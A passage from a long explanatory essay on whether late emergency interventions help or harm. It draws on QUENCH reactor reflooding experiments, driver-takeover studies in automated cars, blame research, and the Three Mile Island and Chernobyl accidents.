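Scaling the result up to a reactor is harder. About 51 of those 143 grams came from molten material and from parts such as the heaters, electrodes and outside of the casing. Water also leaked through the broken casing, apparently at a height of about 800 millimetres, so the apparatus caused some of the slow cooling above that height.

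In an earlier run, the team let water boil away until the rods reached about 1,350 K, then flooded them at the same low rate. Hering and colleagues class that run as non-destructive, and the oxide on the rod they checked afterwards was only about 20 micrometres thick. The low flow was therefore enough when it came early but failed when the rods were almost 700 K hotter.

### Tests with the same cladding

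The cladding in QUENCH-11 was Zircaloy-4, except on two rods that had a two-layer tube. The table compares QUENCH-11 with four other Zircaloy-4 tests, all flooded with water and run without control-rod material or air. The figures come from the test list that Stuckert and colleagues published in 2019.

| Test | Water flow | Temperature when flooding began | Hydrogen before flooding | Hydrogen during flooding |
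|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUENCH-01 | 52 g/s | 1,830 K | 36 g | 3 g |
| QUENCH-06 | 42 g/s | 2,060 K | 32 g | 4 g |
| QUENCH-11 | 18 g/s | 2,040 K | 9 g | 132 g |
| QUENCH-03 | 40 g/s | 2,350 K | 18 g | 120 g |
| QUENCH-02 | 47 g/s | 2,400 K | 20 g | 140 g |

QUENCH-01 and QUENCH-06 cooled without a temperature excursion, the researchers' term for a runaway rise. QUENCH-06 is the closest match to QUENCH-11 because it began at almost the same temperature, but it had more than twice the flow. The original report, *Experimental and Computational Results of the QUENCH-06 Test (OECD ISP-45)* (Sepold, Hering and colleagues, 2004), gives a peak of 2,150 K and about 2 grams of hydrogen during flooding, which doesn't change the comparison. In QUENCH-06, the main flow accidentally arrived about 40 seconds late, after a first injection of 4 kilograms, but the rods still cooled.

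The difference may be partly due to oxide thickness rather than flow. Before flooding, the oxide layer in QUENCH-06 was up to 300 micrometres thick, compared with 170 in QUENCH-11, so the metal in QUENCH-06 had more protection.

Two tests cooled with steam also suggest that flow rate matters. QUENCH-05 was cooled from 2,020 K with 48 grams of steam per second and released 2 grams of hydrogen during cooling. QUENCH-08 was cooled from 2,090 K with 15 grams per second and released 38 grams. This comparison is also imperfect, because QUENCH-08 started 70 K hotter.

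In QUENCH-02 and QUENCH-03, the flow was close to normal but the rods were too hot. According to KIT's *QUENCH Test Matrix*, the experimenters delayed flooding in QUENCH-03 until 240 seconds after the temperature began to rise uncontrollably. By then, 40 grams of water per second could not prevent a large release of hydrogen.

In *Core reflooding*, Steinbrück, Hering and colleagues (2005) reviewed the first ten tests and found that an excursion typically released about a hundred times as much hydrogen as a successful flooding. The boundary between the two outcomes usually lay between 2,100 and 2,200 K when there was no control-rod material and no shortage of steam. The runaway in QUENCH-11 began from a peak of 2,040 K, just below that range. The point of no return thus seems to come at a lower temperature when the flow is weak.

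Bundles with two newer zirconium alloys, M5 and ZIRLO, released 6 and 7 grams of hydrogen respectively when flooded at 41 grams per second from about 2,100 K. In *CODEX-3/1 and CODEX-3/2 Experiments*, Hózer, Maróti and colleagues flooded a small Russian-type bundle at 1,150 °C and again at 1,500 °C, and were surprised by how little it heated up. They had grown an oxide layer on the rods beforehand, and both temperatures were well below the Karlsruhe boundary. QUENCH-19, which used an alloy of iron, chromium and aluminium instead of zirconium, produced 9 grams of hydrogen over the whole test, compared with 48 grams for the ZIRLO bundle under the same heating programme.

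### Six conditions that raise hydrogen release

By 2013, seven of the 17 tests so far had led to an excursion, according to *Experimental program QUENCH at KIT on core degradation during reflooding*. Stuckert, Steinbrueck and Grosse (2013), in slides of the same title, list six conditions that increase hydrogen production and name the tests that showed each one:

- a flow below 1 gram per second for each rod (QUENCH-07, -08 and -11)
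- "breakaway", in which the protective oxide weakens and flakes off (QUENCH-12, with the Russian alloy E110)
- a shortage of steam before flooding, which damages the oxide layer (QUENCH-09)
- air reaching the rods, which forms zirconium nitride and later leaves a porous oxide (QUENCH-10 and -16)
- temperatures high enough for molten metal to run out of the cladding and react (QUENCH-02, -03 and -11)
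- boron carbide, a control-rod material, which forms mixtures with steel and zirconium that melt early (QUENCH-07 and -09)

Several of these conditions can occur together, which is why some test numbers appear more than once. QUENCH-11 had 21 rods, so its 18 grams per second came to about 0.86 grams per second per rod. In a large power reactor, which has roughly 50,000 rods, the same threshold would be about 50 kilograms of water per second.

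A low flow of water does not always cause a burst of hydrogen. In the QUENCH-17 experiment, flooding began at about 1,800 K with only 10 grams of water per second, and it released 1 gram of hydrogen. But the heated rods had hafnium cladding, and the zirconium on the other rods had already oxidised completely, so hardly any zirconium was left to react.

### CORA and LOFT

An earlier Karlsruhe programme, CORA, ran 19 tests between 1986 and 1993. Most ended without flooding, which allows a rough comparison between flooded and unflooded tests. CORA-5 and CORA-12 both used control-rod material made of silver, indium and cadmium and both reached about 2,000 °C, but the experimenters flooded only CORA-12. CORA-16 and CORA-17 form a similar pair, with boron carbide as the control-rod material, and the experimenters flooded only CORA-17.

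In *Comparison of the Quench experiments CORA-12, CORA-13, CORA-17*, Hagen, Hofmann and colleagues (1996) report that the flooded bundles temporarily got hotter before cooling, with a strong peak in hydrogen. They saw the same pattern in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where operators restarted a coolant pump after the core had overheated. In CORA-13, where flooding began at about 2,200 °C, 48 per cent of the hydrogen came during flooding, according to the report *Ergebnisse des SFD-Experiments CORA-13*.

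The LOFT LP-FP-2 test came closer to a real accident. In July 1985, researchers in Idaho overheated a bundle of 100 uranium fuel rods and 11 control rods inside a working test reactor. Peak temperatures stayed above 2,100 K for about four and a half minutes. Water then filled the bundle from below in about 13 seconds. *Postirradiation Examination Data and Analyses for OECD LOFT Fission Product Experiment LP-FP-2* (Jensen, Akers and Pregger, 1989) reports that temperatures rose after flooding began and that the rush of steam carried fuel fragments and molten material upward.

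The researchers had closed off a collecting tank just before the water went in, which let them distinguish the hydrogen produced before flooding from the hydrogen produced after it. The tank held about 205 grams. They estimated that the reactor's cooling system held another 819 grams, plus or minus 364 grams. Even the low end of that range is more than twice the amount from before flooding.

The flooding was fast and plentiful, but it came too late to prevent the excursion. About 5 kilograms of steam per second passed through the bundle, or some 50 grams per second for each fuel rod, so a shortage of water can't explain this result.

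The details of the chemistry are still unsettled. In *Evaluation on Reactor Core Degradation and Relocation at Severe Accident*, Nishida, Takanami and colleagues brought a computer model closer to the LOFT measurements by assuming that oxide peels off the cladding just after water arrives. They also had to include film boiling, in which a layer of steam keeps the water away from the rods. Peeling exposes much more metal than cracking does, so their result could be right even if cracks matter little.

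### What happens without the water

These experiments show that adding water late is worse than adding it on time, but they are much weaker evidence that it is worse than adding none. Nobody repeated QUENCH-11 with the heaters on and the pump off. Its hottest rods were heating up by more than 3 K per second before flooding, and at that rate they would have passed 2,300 K within a minute and a half even without the water.

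The hydrogen is better evidence that the water did harm. The bundle was releasing about 0.05 grams per second when flooding began. At that rate, it would have taken 44 minutes to release the 132 grams, but with the water it took only a few minutes. The rate would probably have risen even without flooding, though the small supply of steam would have limited the increase.

The bigger difference from a reactor is that the heaters in an experiment can be switched off, as the Karlsruhe team did less than four minutes after flooding began. Radioactive decay keeps heating a reactor core, so a core left dry goes on to melt, and the molten material may eventually break through the reactor vessel. A burst of hydrogen from flooding the core is usually less harmful than that.

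It would be harder to choose between starting a weak pump now and waiting ten minutes for a strong one. The weak pump might feed the reaction, but the rods would keep heating during the wait, and the strong pump might then start too late. None of these tests compared the two options.

### Guidance on adding water late

Accident planners still treat water as a main way to stop a core from melting. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, calls water injection an important measure for controlling severe accidents. It also describes flooding an overheated core as a worst case for the rate of hydrogen production, so plants have to prepare for the hydrogen.

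Hofmann and colleagues explain that recombiners, which turn hydrogen back into water, work slowly and need a minimum concentration of hydrogen to start. Igniters burn off the hydrogen, but operators may have only a short time to use them before the mixture can detonate. Adding water can also cause a steam explosion or, if the water contains no neutron-absorbing boron, restart the chain reaction.

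The International Atomic Energy Agency's current guide, *SSG-54 Accident Management Programmes for Nuclear Power Plants*, gives accident management three aims: preventing a severe accident, limiting its consequences and reaching a stable state that is safe in the long term. None of these aims sets a temperature above which operators should withhold water, and the third requires cooling the core.

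In *Implications for accident management of adding water to a degrading reactor core*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Hanson, Witt and colleagues (1994) weighed the benefits and harms of adding water at different stages of damage. They also considered how much time operators have and how operators should respond if the plant reacts badly. That response matters because the first readings after flooding may seem to show that the water was a mistake. An operator who stopped the pump then would leave the core hot and partly flooded, with its decay heat still building up.

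## Experiments with people who take over from automation

In the reactor tests, the experimenters chose when to pump in the water, but in many emergencies a person first has to notice that something is wrong and decide what to do. Researchers have measured this delay mainly in cars that drive themselves part of the time. The driver may read or watch a film until the car meets a situation it can't handle. The car then sounds an alarm, called a takeover request, and the driver has to take the wheel.

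### From alarm to action

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) divides a takeover into stages in which the driver perceives the alarm, understands it, chooses a response, returns hands and feet to the controls, and then steers or brakes. Moving the arms back from a phone or book can take longer than perceiving and understanding the alarm.

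The takeover time runs from the alarm to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Many researchers count a two-degree turn of the wheel or a 10 per cent press of the brake pedal as deliberate. The time budget runs from the alarm to when the car would reach the hazard if it kept its speed and lane. Because the takeover time ends when the driver starts to act, the driver has to slow down or change lanes in the rest of the budget.

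A driver in a hurry can take over faster by skipping the mirror checks and position adjustments that drivers with more time tend to make first. But a driver who changes lanes without looking may hit a car that the mirror would have shown. Braking as hard as possible takes little thought, but the car behind may not stop in time. Either action can cause a crash that would not have happened without the takeover, even though the takeover time is short. Researchers who measure takeover quality therefore also record collisions, mirror checks, how hard the driver brakes and steers, and how close the car comes to hitting something.

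Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *Take over!*, compared takeovers from automation with manual driving in a moving-base simulator. Drivers travelling at 120 km/h had either 5 or 7 seconds to take over. Those given 7 seconds took over after 2.9 seconds on average. Those given 5 seconds took over after 2.1, but their decisions and reactions were "generally worse in quality".

The average driver with the shorter time budget took over 0.8 seconds sooner but had only 2.9 seconds left, compared with 4.1 seconds for the longer budget. If the hazard were a stationary car, stopping in time would take a deceleration of 5.7 m/s² with the shorter budget and 4.1 m/s² with the longer one. For a slow driver who needed 4 seconds to take over, the figures would be 17 and 5.6 m/s². The car at the level crossing could decelerate at only 8 m/s² under full braking, so with the shorter budget this driver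 would take over too late to stop in time.

### Experiments with longer and shorter time budgets

In a typical experiment, participants drive in a simulator, the car takes over, and an alarm sounds at a moment they can't predict. *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks* (2025) uses roadworks on a three-lane motorway. The car travels at 90 km/h in the middle lane, and the driver has either 4 or 8 seconds to take over and merge into a line of seven cars on the right.

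Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers. Six of the studies they tabulate give a mean takeover time for each budget:

| Year | Speed | Time budgets | Mean takeover times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 120 km/h | 5 and 7 s | 2.10 and 2.89 s |
| 2017 | 72 km/h | 4.5 and 7.5 s | 2.07 and 1.91 s |
| 2021 | 110 km/h | 4 and 8 s | 2.28 and 2.80 s |
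| 2022 | 97 km/h | 4 and 7 s | 1.75 and 1.79 s |
| 2023 | 64 km/h | 5, 8 and 10 s | 2.05, 2.45 and 2.60 s |
| 2024 | 60 km/h | 3, 7, 11 and 15 s | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 s |

Drivers who have more time to take over usually act a little later, but they leave most of the extra time for the manoeuvre. In the 2024 study, drivers given five times as long first acted only one second later.

The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, and a longer time budget added 1.35 seconds on average. In one study, drivers given a 60-second countdown took over after nearly 20 seconds. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can act from how fast they see a need to act. They conclude that designers should not necessarily aim for a short takeover time, because a short time may simply mean that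 the situation was dangerous.

Their analysis covers only speed. Weaver and DeLucia (2020) give the best overall estimate for quality in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, which combines 51 experiments. They found only weak evidence that having less time to take over makes takeovers worse. They found clearer evidence that reading, typing and similar tasks do, particularly if the task occupies the driver's eyes or hands.

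The result may be weak partly because of how researchers measure takeover quality, for which Liang and colleagues note there is no accepted standard. Some studies give drivers a better score for staying further from a collision, but drivers often do this by braking abruptly, which other studies count as a bad takeover. Averaging such measures could hide a real effect. Comparing two time budgets that are both long enough would also show little difference.

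Recommended time budgets for taking over range from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues suggest predicting how long a particular driver will need and adding a buffer. In one experiment they cite, drivers needed at least 4 seconds after taking over to keep collisions below the limit the researchers had set. Liang and colleagues expect outcomes to decline if the budget is much too long, because the driver may dismiss an early alarm as false. They propose this relationship only qualitatively and have not fitted it to data. The decline includes annoyance and inefficiency, so it doesn't mean that very early alarms cause more crashes. Designers of some industrial plants go much further and make sure operators don't have to act at all for a set period.

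The time available also affects what people decide. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, studied drivers whose car suggested what to do, such as swerving to avoid another vehicle. They asked 315 people how much they would gain or lose from each choice, and used the answers to calculate the best choice given how often the car's advice was right. In two simulator experiments with 54 participants each, drivers came close to the best choice when they had more than 3.5 seconds to decide. With less time, they made simple, cautious choices, such as always avoiding a collision, whatever the car suggested.

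"Best" here means best by people's own ratings, which may differ from the choice that prevents the most crashes. Still, the result suggests that a hurried override may be a default reaction rather than a judgement about the situation, and at the level crossing, a driver who brakes by default half a second late stops in front of the train.

### Slow drivers and late alarms

A time budget based on the average driver will be too short for many people. Most drivers take over fairly quickly, but a minority take much longer, and they are the most likely to crash. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, describes a review that warned against designing for the average driver for this reason. Published averages may also be too low, because studies leave out drivers who never respond.

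Predicting who will be slow to take over is difficult. Zhang and colleagues found that holding a device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time and that having taken over once before in the same experiment cut it by a second, but they found no clear effect of age. Meta-analyses give conflicting results on traffic. Zhang and colleagues found that surrounding traffic added about half a second, whereas *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* associates higher traffic volumes with shorter takeover times.

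Some real cars sound the alarm too late for almost anyone to react in time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports tests of two cars in situations that made them drift out of their lane. One sounded its alarm 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver who waited for the alarm and took the usual 2.7 seconds to respond would start steering more than two seconds after the car had left the lane.

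Drivers also often take over without any alarm because they have noticed something themselves. Since these takeovers have no request from which to measure a reaction time, *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) measures when the driver first acted relative to the moment the automation switched off. A driver may therefore have missed the hazard for several seconds and then reacted quickly, and no takeover time would show the delay.

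### The emergency-steering experiment

In most takeover studies, the car needs the driver's help, so a late takeover is usually better than none. An experiment can measure how often people make the outcome worse by intervening only if the automation is already doing the right thing. *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, 2020) reports such an experiment with 48 drivers aged 20 to 30.

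The participants drove a simulated car at 60 km/h, a speed that neither they nor the automation could change. Occasionally a pedestrian, a deer or another vehicle came onto the road from the right and stopped in the lane about 17 metres ahead, one second away. The automation then steered left around the obstacle and back into the lane.

Bhardwaj and colleagues randomly assigned 16 drivers to each of three arrangements:

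- Decoupled: the driver could feel and turn the steering wheel, but the car ignored the driver's input while the automation was steering.
- High resistance: the driver could still steer, but had to overpower a motor that pushed the wheel strongly towards the automation's chosen angle.
- Low resistance: this worked in the same way, but the motor pushed only about a third as hard.

Each participant had two practice runs and then met eight obstacles, all of which the automation tried to avoid. The experimenters had told participants that the automation would always help. In the final run, it failed without warning. It did nothing when an obstacle appeared for half of each group, and steered the other half into oncoming traffic although the lane ahead was clear.

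| Arrangement | Collisions when the automation worked | Collisions when it did nothing | Collisions when it steered the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 0 of 128 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| High resistance | 6 of 128 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Low resistance | 29 of 128 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The first column of results is good evidence that intervening can do harm. The decoupled group is the baseline, because there the automation was left to finish, and the car avoided every obstacle. When drivers could easily affect the steering, the car hit nearly a quarter of the obstacles. All three differences between the groups were statistically significant.

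The drivers may not have meant to override the automation. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that startled drivers tend to fight a wheel that moves by itself, and that drivers could yield control by relaxing their grip. Stiffening their arms in surprise may therefore have been enough to keep the car from reaching the steering angle it needed. In a few high-resistance runs, the car swung beyond the edge of the road. Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a possible explanation: the drivers fought the wheel at first and then let go when they saw the obstacle, so that the automation's full force suddenly took effect. If so, these drivers began an override and abandoned it partway through.

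The ranking reversed when the automation steered into oncoming traffic. The low-resistance group had significantly fewer collisions than either of the other groups. The decoupled drivers could do nothing, so the design made their eight collisions inevitable. The high-resistance drivers had some control, but they reported that although they recognised the fault, they couldn't overpower the wheel in time. When the automation did nothing, the low-resistance group again had the fewest collisions, but with only eight drivers per group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

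The best arrangement when the automation is right can be the worst when it is wrong. Making the steering wheel harder to turn prevents correct overrides as well as mistaken ones, because the motor resists a driver who has seen an oncoming lorry as strongly as one who is only startled.

Which design is better then depends on how often the automation is wrong. If all collisions are equally bad, decoupling does better on these figures as long as fewer than about 27 per cent of the automation's interventions are wrong-way faults, and low resistance does better above that. This threshold is very rough because there were so few drivers. A car's fault rate could exceed it because emergencies are rare. If a car needs to swerve once in ten years and also swerves by mistake once in ten years, 50 per cent of its interventions are faults.

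Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest making the wheel stiff when the automation's confidence is high and easy to turn when it is low. This would help with faults that lower the automation's confidence, but it would make things worse if the automation were wrong with high confidence, because the driver would then face the stiffest wheel.

### What a simulator leaves out

*Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) explains that simulators are popular because they can reproduce situations too dangerous to test on a real road. Only five of the 129 studies in the Zhang meta-analysis used a real car. The safety of simulators also makes the results harder to apply to real driving. Participants know that they can't die, which may make them slower to react, and they may also be calmer than they would be with a lorry coming towards them. Zhang and colleagues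 think that a simulator may correctly show whether something makes drivers slower to respond, even if the measured times are wrong.

Liang and colleagues calculate an average delay of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 real-world takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, less than half the 2.72 seconds in the meta-analysis. The manufacturers' drivers may have been watching the road more closely than someone absorbed in a film, so the difference doesn't prove that simulators exaggerate the delay.

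Experiments of this size are unlikely to include rare responses. If one takeover in 100,000 goes badly wrong because the driver is asleep, a study of 50 drivers who each take over four times has about a one-in-500 chance of including such a case. With many cars on the road, such cases would happen regularly.

Emergencies also come sooner and more often in experiments than in real use. The 2025 motorway study used runs of 3 to 5 minutes, and the emergency-steering participants met about ten emergencies in a two-hour session. Someone who has supervised a reliable machine for months without incident is likely to be less alert and will be more surprised by the first real alarm. The one-second improvement between a first and second takeover suggests that even a little recent practice helps.

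Most participants are ordinary drivers, and many are students. They have had little or no training for the emergency, whereas airline crews and control-room teams rehearse their procedures together. Flight records of pilots' responses to collision alerts are better evidence of how trained people respond.

### Blame for bad and missed interventions

Participants in a simulator also know that nobody will hold them responsible for a death. A real operator may hesitate partly because of what others will say afterwards. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked Americans to judge short written accounts of fatal crashes.

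Awad and colleagues' first study had 786 participants. In one version, a self-driving car was travelling on a mountain road with a passenger, Hank, who could override its decisions. In the "bad intervention", the car correctly stayed in its lane, but Hank made it swerve, killing a pedestrian. In the "missed intervention", the car wrongly stayed in its lane with a pedestrian ahead, and Hank did nothing. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

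Hank's blame score was 87 for the bad intervention and 73 for the missed one. Someone who cares only about blame therefore has a reason, though a fairly weak one, to leave the automation alone when in doubt. If nobody blames Hank when nobody dies, he minimises his expected blame by overriding when he thinks the car is more than 54 per cent likely to be wrong, whereas the threshold that minimises deaths is 50 per cent.

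The lower score for the missed intervention may partly reflect shared fault, not just Hank's failure to act. The car was also at fault in that story, whereas Hank alone was at fault in the bad intervention. In a third study, where every choice killed either one person or five, the difference was small and went the other way, with scores of 38 for the bad intervention and 42 for the missed one.

Awad and colleagues worry that people might learn to leave a machine's mistakes uncorrected so that the machine gets the blame. The ratings in their study suggest that this wouldn't work very well for Hank, who received more blame for doing nothing (73) than the car did for its original error (57).

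The manufacturer has a clearer incentive to give a person the power to override the machine, because doing so reduces the blame on the machine whether or not the person can use that power well. When a second computer, rather than Hank, failed to correct the same error, the car's score rose from 57 to about 68. Hank always had time to act in these stories, and the study did not test whether people would blame him as much if the alarm had given him half a second.

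## Accident investigations of four emergency interventions

Unlike simulator studies, accident reports describe operators, pilots and engineers who intervened in real emergencies. Investigators often have recordings of what these people did, but they have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention.

### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stopped. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. A relief valve opened as designed to lower the pressure, but then stuck open, and cooling water began to drain out through it. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed.

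About two minutes later, the falling pressure automatically started the emergency cooling, and two pumps began to inject roughly 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute. The operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure in the cooling system. The level was rising because steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into the tank, but to the operators it seemed to mean that there was too much water. They had learned in training never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. Within a few minutes they switched off one emergency pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

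The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the automatic emergency cooling on in the early stages. A rough calculation supports this. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and about 32,000 gallons escaped, an average of 225 gallons a minute. At full flow, the pumps could have replaced water four times as fast as it escaped, but the reduced flow replaced less than half of what was lost.

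In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's, and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling because the pressuriser level was rising. The core was not damaged, because they found the open valve after about 20 minutes and the reactor had been running at only 9 per cent of full power. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core, but the warning didn't reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

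The second intervention, restarting a main coolant pump, came almost three hours into the accident. By 5:41 a.m. the operators had switched off all four main pumps, which were vibrating because of steam in the water. The steam and water then separated, and the water level fell below the top of the core. At 6:22 the operators closed a backup valve, which stopped the leak, but the core was still short of water. At 6:54 they restarted one of the main pumps. It pushed a surge of water into the reactor but then pumped very little, and they switched it off after 19 minutes.

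The surge shattered hot, brittle fuel rods in the upper part of the core and produced a burst of steam and hydrogen, much as late flooding did in the reactor experiments. But the core was already melting and would have kept melting without water. The surge cooled some of the fuel and damaged other parts, and nobody has been able to measure which effect was larger. The operators restored a large flow of emergency cooling at about 7:20. Some 25 minutes later, around 20 tonnes of molten material still ran down to the bottom of the reactor vessel, so even that flow could not reach the middle of the melt in time.

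There is therefore a strong case against the first intervention at Three Mile Island, turning down the water, which was the worst mistake that morning. The case against the second, putting water into the hot core, is weak, and it would be wrong to conclude from the accident that doing so is dangerous.

### How the control rods at Chernobyl could add power

At Chernobyl, the intervention was the emergency shutdown itself. In the early hours of 26 April 1986, the crew of Unit 4 were testing whether the turbine could briefly keep powering the cooling pumps after losing its steam. Thirty-six seconds into the test, an operator pressed AZ-5, the button that drives the control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction, and within ten seconds the reactor was breaking apart.

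The main official source is the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), in which the agency's safety advisory group, INSAG, revised its 1986 account. It includes two Soviet reports, one by a commission for the nuclear regulator and one by a working group of experts, several of them from the institutes responsible for the reactor.

A control rod contains a material that absorbs neutrons, the particles that keep the chain reaction going. At Chernobyl, most of the rods entered the core from above, and each had a length of graphite hanging below the absorber. When the operators raised a rod, the graphite kept water out of the channel. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so keeping it out increased the difference in absorption between a raised rod and a lowered one.

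The graphite was shorter than the 7-metre core, so when a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod came down, the absorber entered at the top, and the graphite pushed the water out at the bottom. For the first 1.25 metres of travel, the rod therefore slowed the chain reaction at the top of the core and sped it up at the bottom. Engineers call this the positive scram effect, after "scram", the term for an emergency shutdown.

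The rods moved at 0.4 metres per second, so the graphite took about three seconds to displace the lower column of water. Full insertion took 18 seconds. The water in the narrow channels slowed the rods.

The effect was dangerous only in certain states of the reactor. Chan and Dastur (1989), in *The Sensitivity of Positive Scram Reactivity to Neutronic Decoupling in the RBMK-1000*, calculated that the effect depended on how power was distributed from the top to the bottom of the core. Inserting the rods slowed the chain reaction from the start if power was highest in the middle, but at first sped it up if power peaked near both the top and the bottom. Unit 4 had two such peaks that night, and the two halves of its core were behaving almost like separate reactors.

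The number of rods already in the core mattered too. Operators tracked this with the operating reactivity margin, which expresses the absorbers still in the core as an equivalent number of standard rods. The commission cites a study from after the accident that calculated what a shutdown would do at different margins:

| Margin | Effect of an emergency shutdown |
|---|---|
| 30 rods | Strongly slows the chain reaction |
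| 15 rods | Slows it only a little in the first six seconds |
| 7 rods | Speeds it up for the first eight seconds |

Later calculations put the actual margin just before the test at six to eight rods. The operators didn't know this figure. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes per calculation.

The operating rules told the crew to shut the reactor down immediately if the margin fell to 15 rods. But as the margin fell further, the shutdown system became less able to do this safely. The commission thought that from about 00:30, almost an hour before the test and long before anyone saw a reason to shut down, an emergency shutdown would probably have damaged the core, though it wanted further studies to confirm this.

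### The warning from Ignalina

Engineers had discovered the effect more than two years earlier, in late 1983, when they measured it during the start-up of a reactor of the same family at Ignalina in Lithuania, and also at Chernobyl Unit 4. One of the institutes responsible for the reactor warned that an emergency shutdown at reduced power might speed up the chain reaction, and that closer analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations.

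In 1984 the chief designer told the plants that he intended to limit the number of fully raised rods to 150, with the rest at least half a metre inside the core. Nobody added this limit to the operating rules. It might not have been enough, because the commission calculated that it would still have allowed a margin of only three to five rods.

In 1977 the chief designer had suggested also inserting the reactor's 24 shorter rods, which entered from below, during an emergency shutdown. Absorber would then have entered the bottom of the core while the graphite was displacing the water there. Most plants of this type, including Chernobyl Unit 4, never made the change.

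According to the IAEA, many people seem to have believed that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur. The Chernobyl crew, unaware of the effect, created almost exactly those conditions.

### What happened before and after the button

The test was scheduled for the afternoon of 25 April, but the grid controller asked the plant to keep supplying electricity. The reactor ran at about half power for another nine hours. When the crew resumed the reduction, power fell much further than planned. Xenon, a by-product of the chain reaction that absorbs neutrons, built up and held the power down, and the operators raised more rods to compensate.

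| Time on 26 April | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:28 | Power falls from about 500 MW to 30 MW during a change of control system |
| 01:03 | Power is steady at 200 MW, well below the 700 MW planned for the test |
| 01:23:04 | The turbine loses its steam, and four of the eight cooling pumps begin to slow down |
| 01:23:40 | An operator presses AZ-5 |
| 01:23:43 | Alarms show that power is too high and rising too fast |
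| 01:23:47 | Flow from the other four pumps drops sharply |
| 01:23:49 | Alarms indicate a burst fuel channel and a loss of electricity to the rod drives |
| 01:24 | The log records severe shocks and rods that have stopped short of the bottom |

According to the commission, bursting fuel channels raised the pressure under the reactor's cover, partly tore the structure loose and jammed the rods about halfway down. That depth fits the timing, since rods moving at 0.4 metres per second would have covered 3.6 metres in nine seconds. The shutdown was therefore a partial intervention, but the rods did their harm at the start of their movement and stopped because the reactor was already breaking up.

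The Soviet account of 1986 suggested that the operator pressed the AZ-5 button because power was rising, but the commission could not establish the reason. It may have been routine, since the unit was due to shut down for maintenance and the operating rules listed the button as one way to finish a planned shutdown.

### Did the button start the power surge?

Investigators disagree about whether the surge began before or after the operator pressed the button. In the 1986 account, it began before, when the slowing pumps moved less water through the core and more of the water boiled. Steam speeds up the chain reaction in this type of reactor, and the extra power produced more steam.

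The commission concluded that pressing the button started the surge. The flow of water had fallen by only 10 to 15 per cent during the test, and both Soviet and American calculations showed that the extra steam had a negligible effect before the button was pressed. The automatic control rods would have been moving into the core if power had been rising, and a recorded signal showed that they were not. This is good evidence, but the signal ended at 01:23:30, so it does not cover the last ten seconds before the button was pressed.

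Landeyro and Buccafurni (1991) calculated how much each process contributed and found that boiling contributed the most and the rods played only a minor role. This contradicts the commission less directly than it seems to, because a small effect from the rods could have started the boiling that did most of the damage. Chan and Dastur thought it very likely that the rods had helped to start the surge, unless a significant number of absorbers were still in the core.

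Three Soviet computer models, described by the working group, simulated what the rods did after the button. All of them showed the chain reaction slowing for about a second and then speeding up as the power shifted to the bottom of the core. They disagreed widely about how far the power rose from its starting level of 200 MW:

| Model | Increase in power | Peak power |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Research and Design Institute for Power Technology | 3.5 times | 700 MW |
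| Institute for Nuclear Power Plant Operation, with a Kiev institute | 9 times | 1,800 MW |
| Kurchatov Institute | 80 times | 16,000 MW |

In two of the three models, total power stayed below the reactor's normal full power of 3,200 MW. Fuel could still have burst where the power was concentrated, but the lowest result makes it hard to blame the rods alone. That result came from the institute that had designed the reactor, which had an interest in showing that the rods were not at fault. But the Kurchatov Institute, which had been in charge of the reactor's science, produced the result that most strongly implicates the rods.

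The working group admits that none of the three models reproduces the alarms three seconds after the button was pressed. In the same volume, the commission says that the second model does not contradict the recorded signals. The commission also explains why such models are hard to trust. In one study, changing the initial power distribution by up to 20 per cent could raise the final power to either 31 or 64 times its starting level, and bring either 5 or 40 fuel assemblies to a critical temperature.

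INSAG concluded in 1992 that nobody knows for certain what started the surge, but that inserting the rods probably contributed decisively. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International presents both explanations and says the result would have been the same either way. INSAG similarly argued that it doesn't really matter whether the rods were the final cause, because the defect could have destroyed the reactor anyway. That is a good reason to redesign the rods, but whether the shutdown made the outcome worse does depend on what the final cause was.

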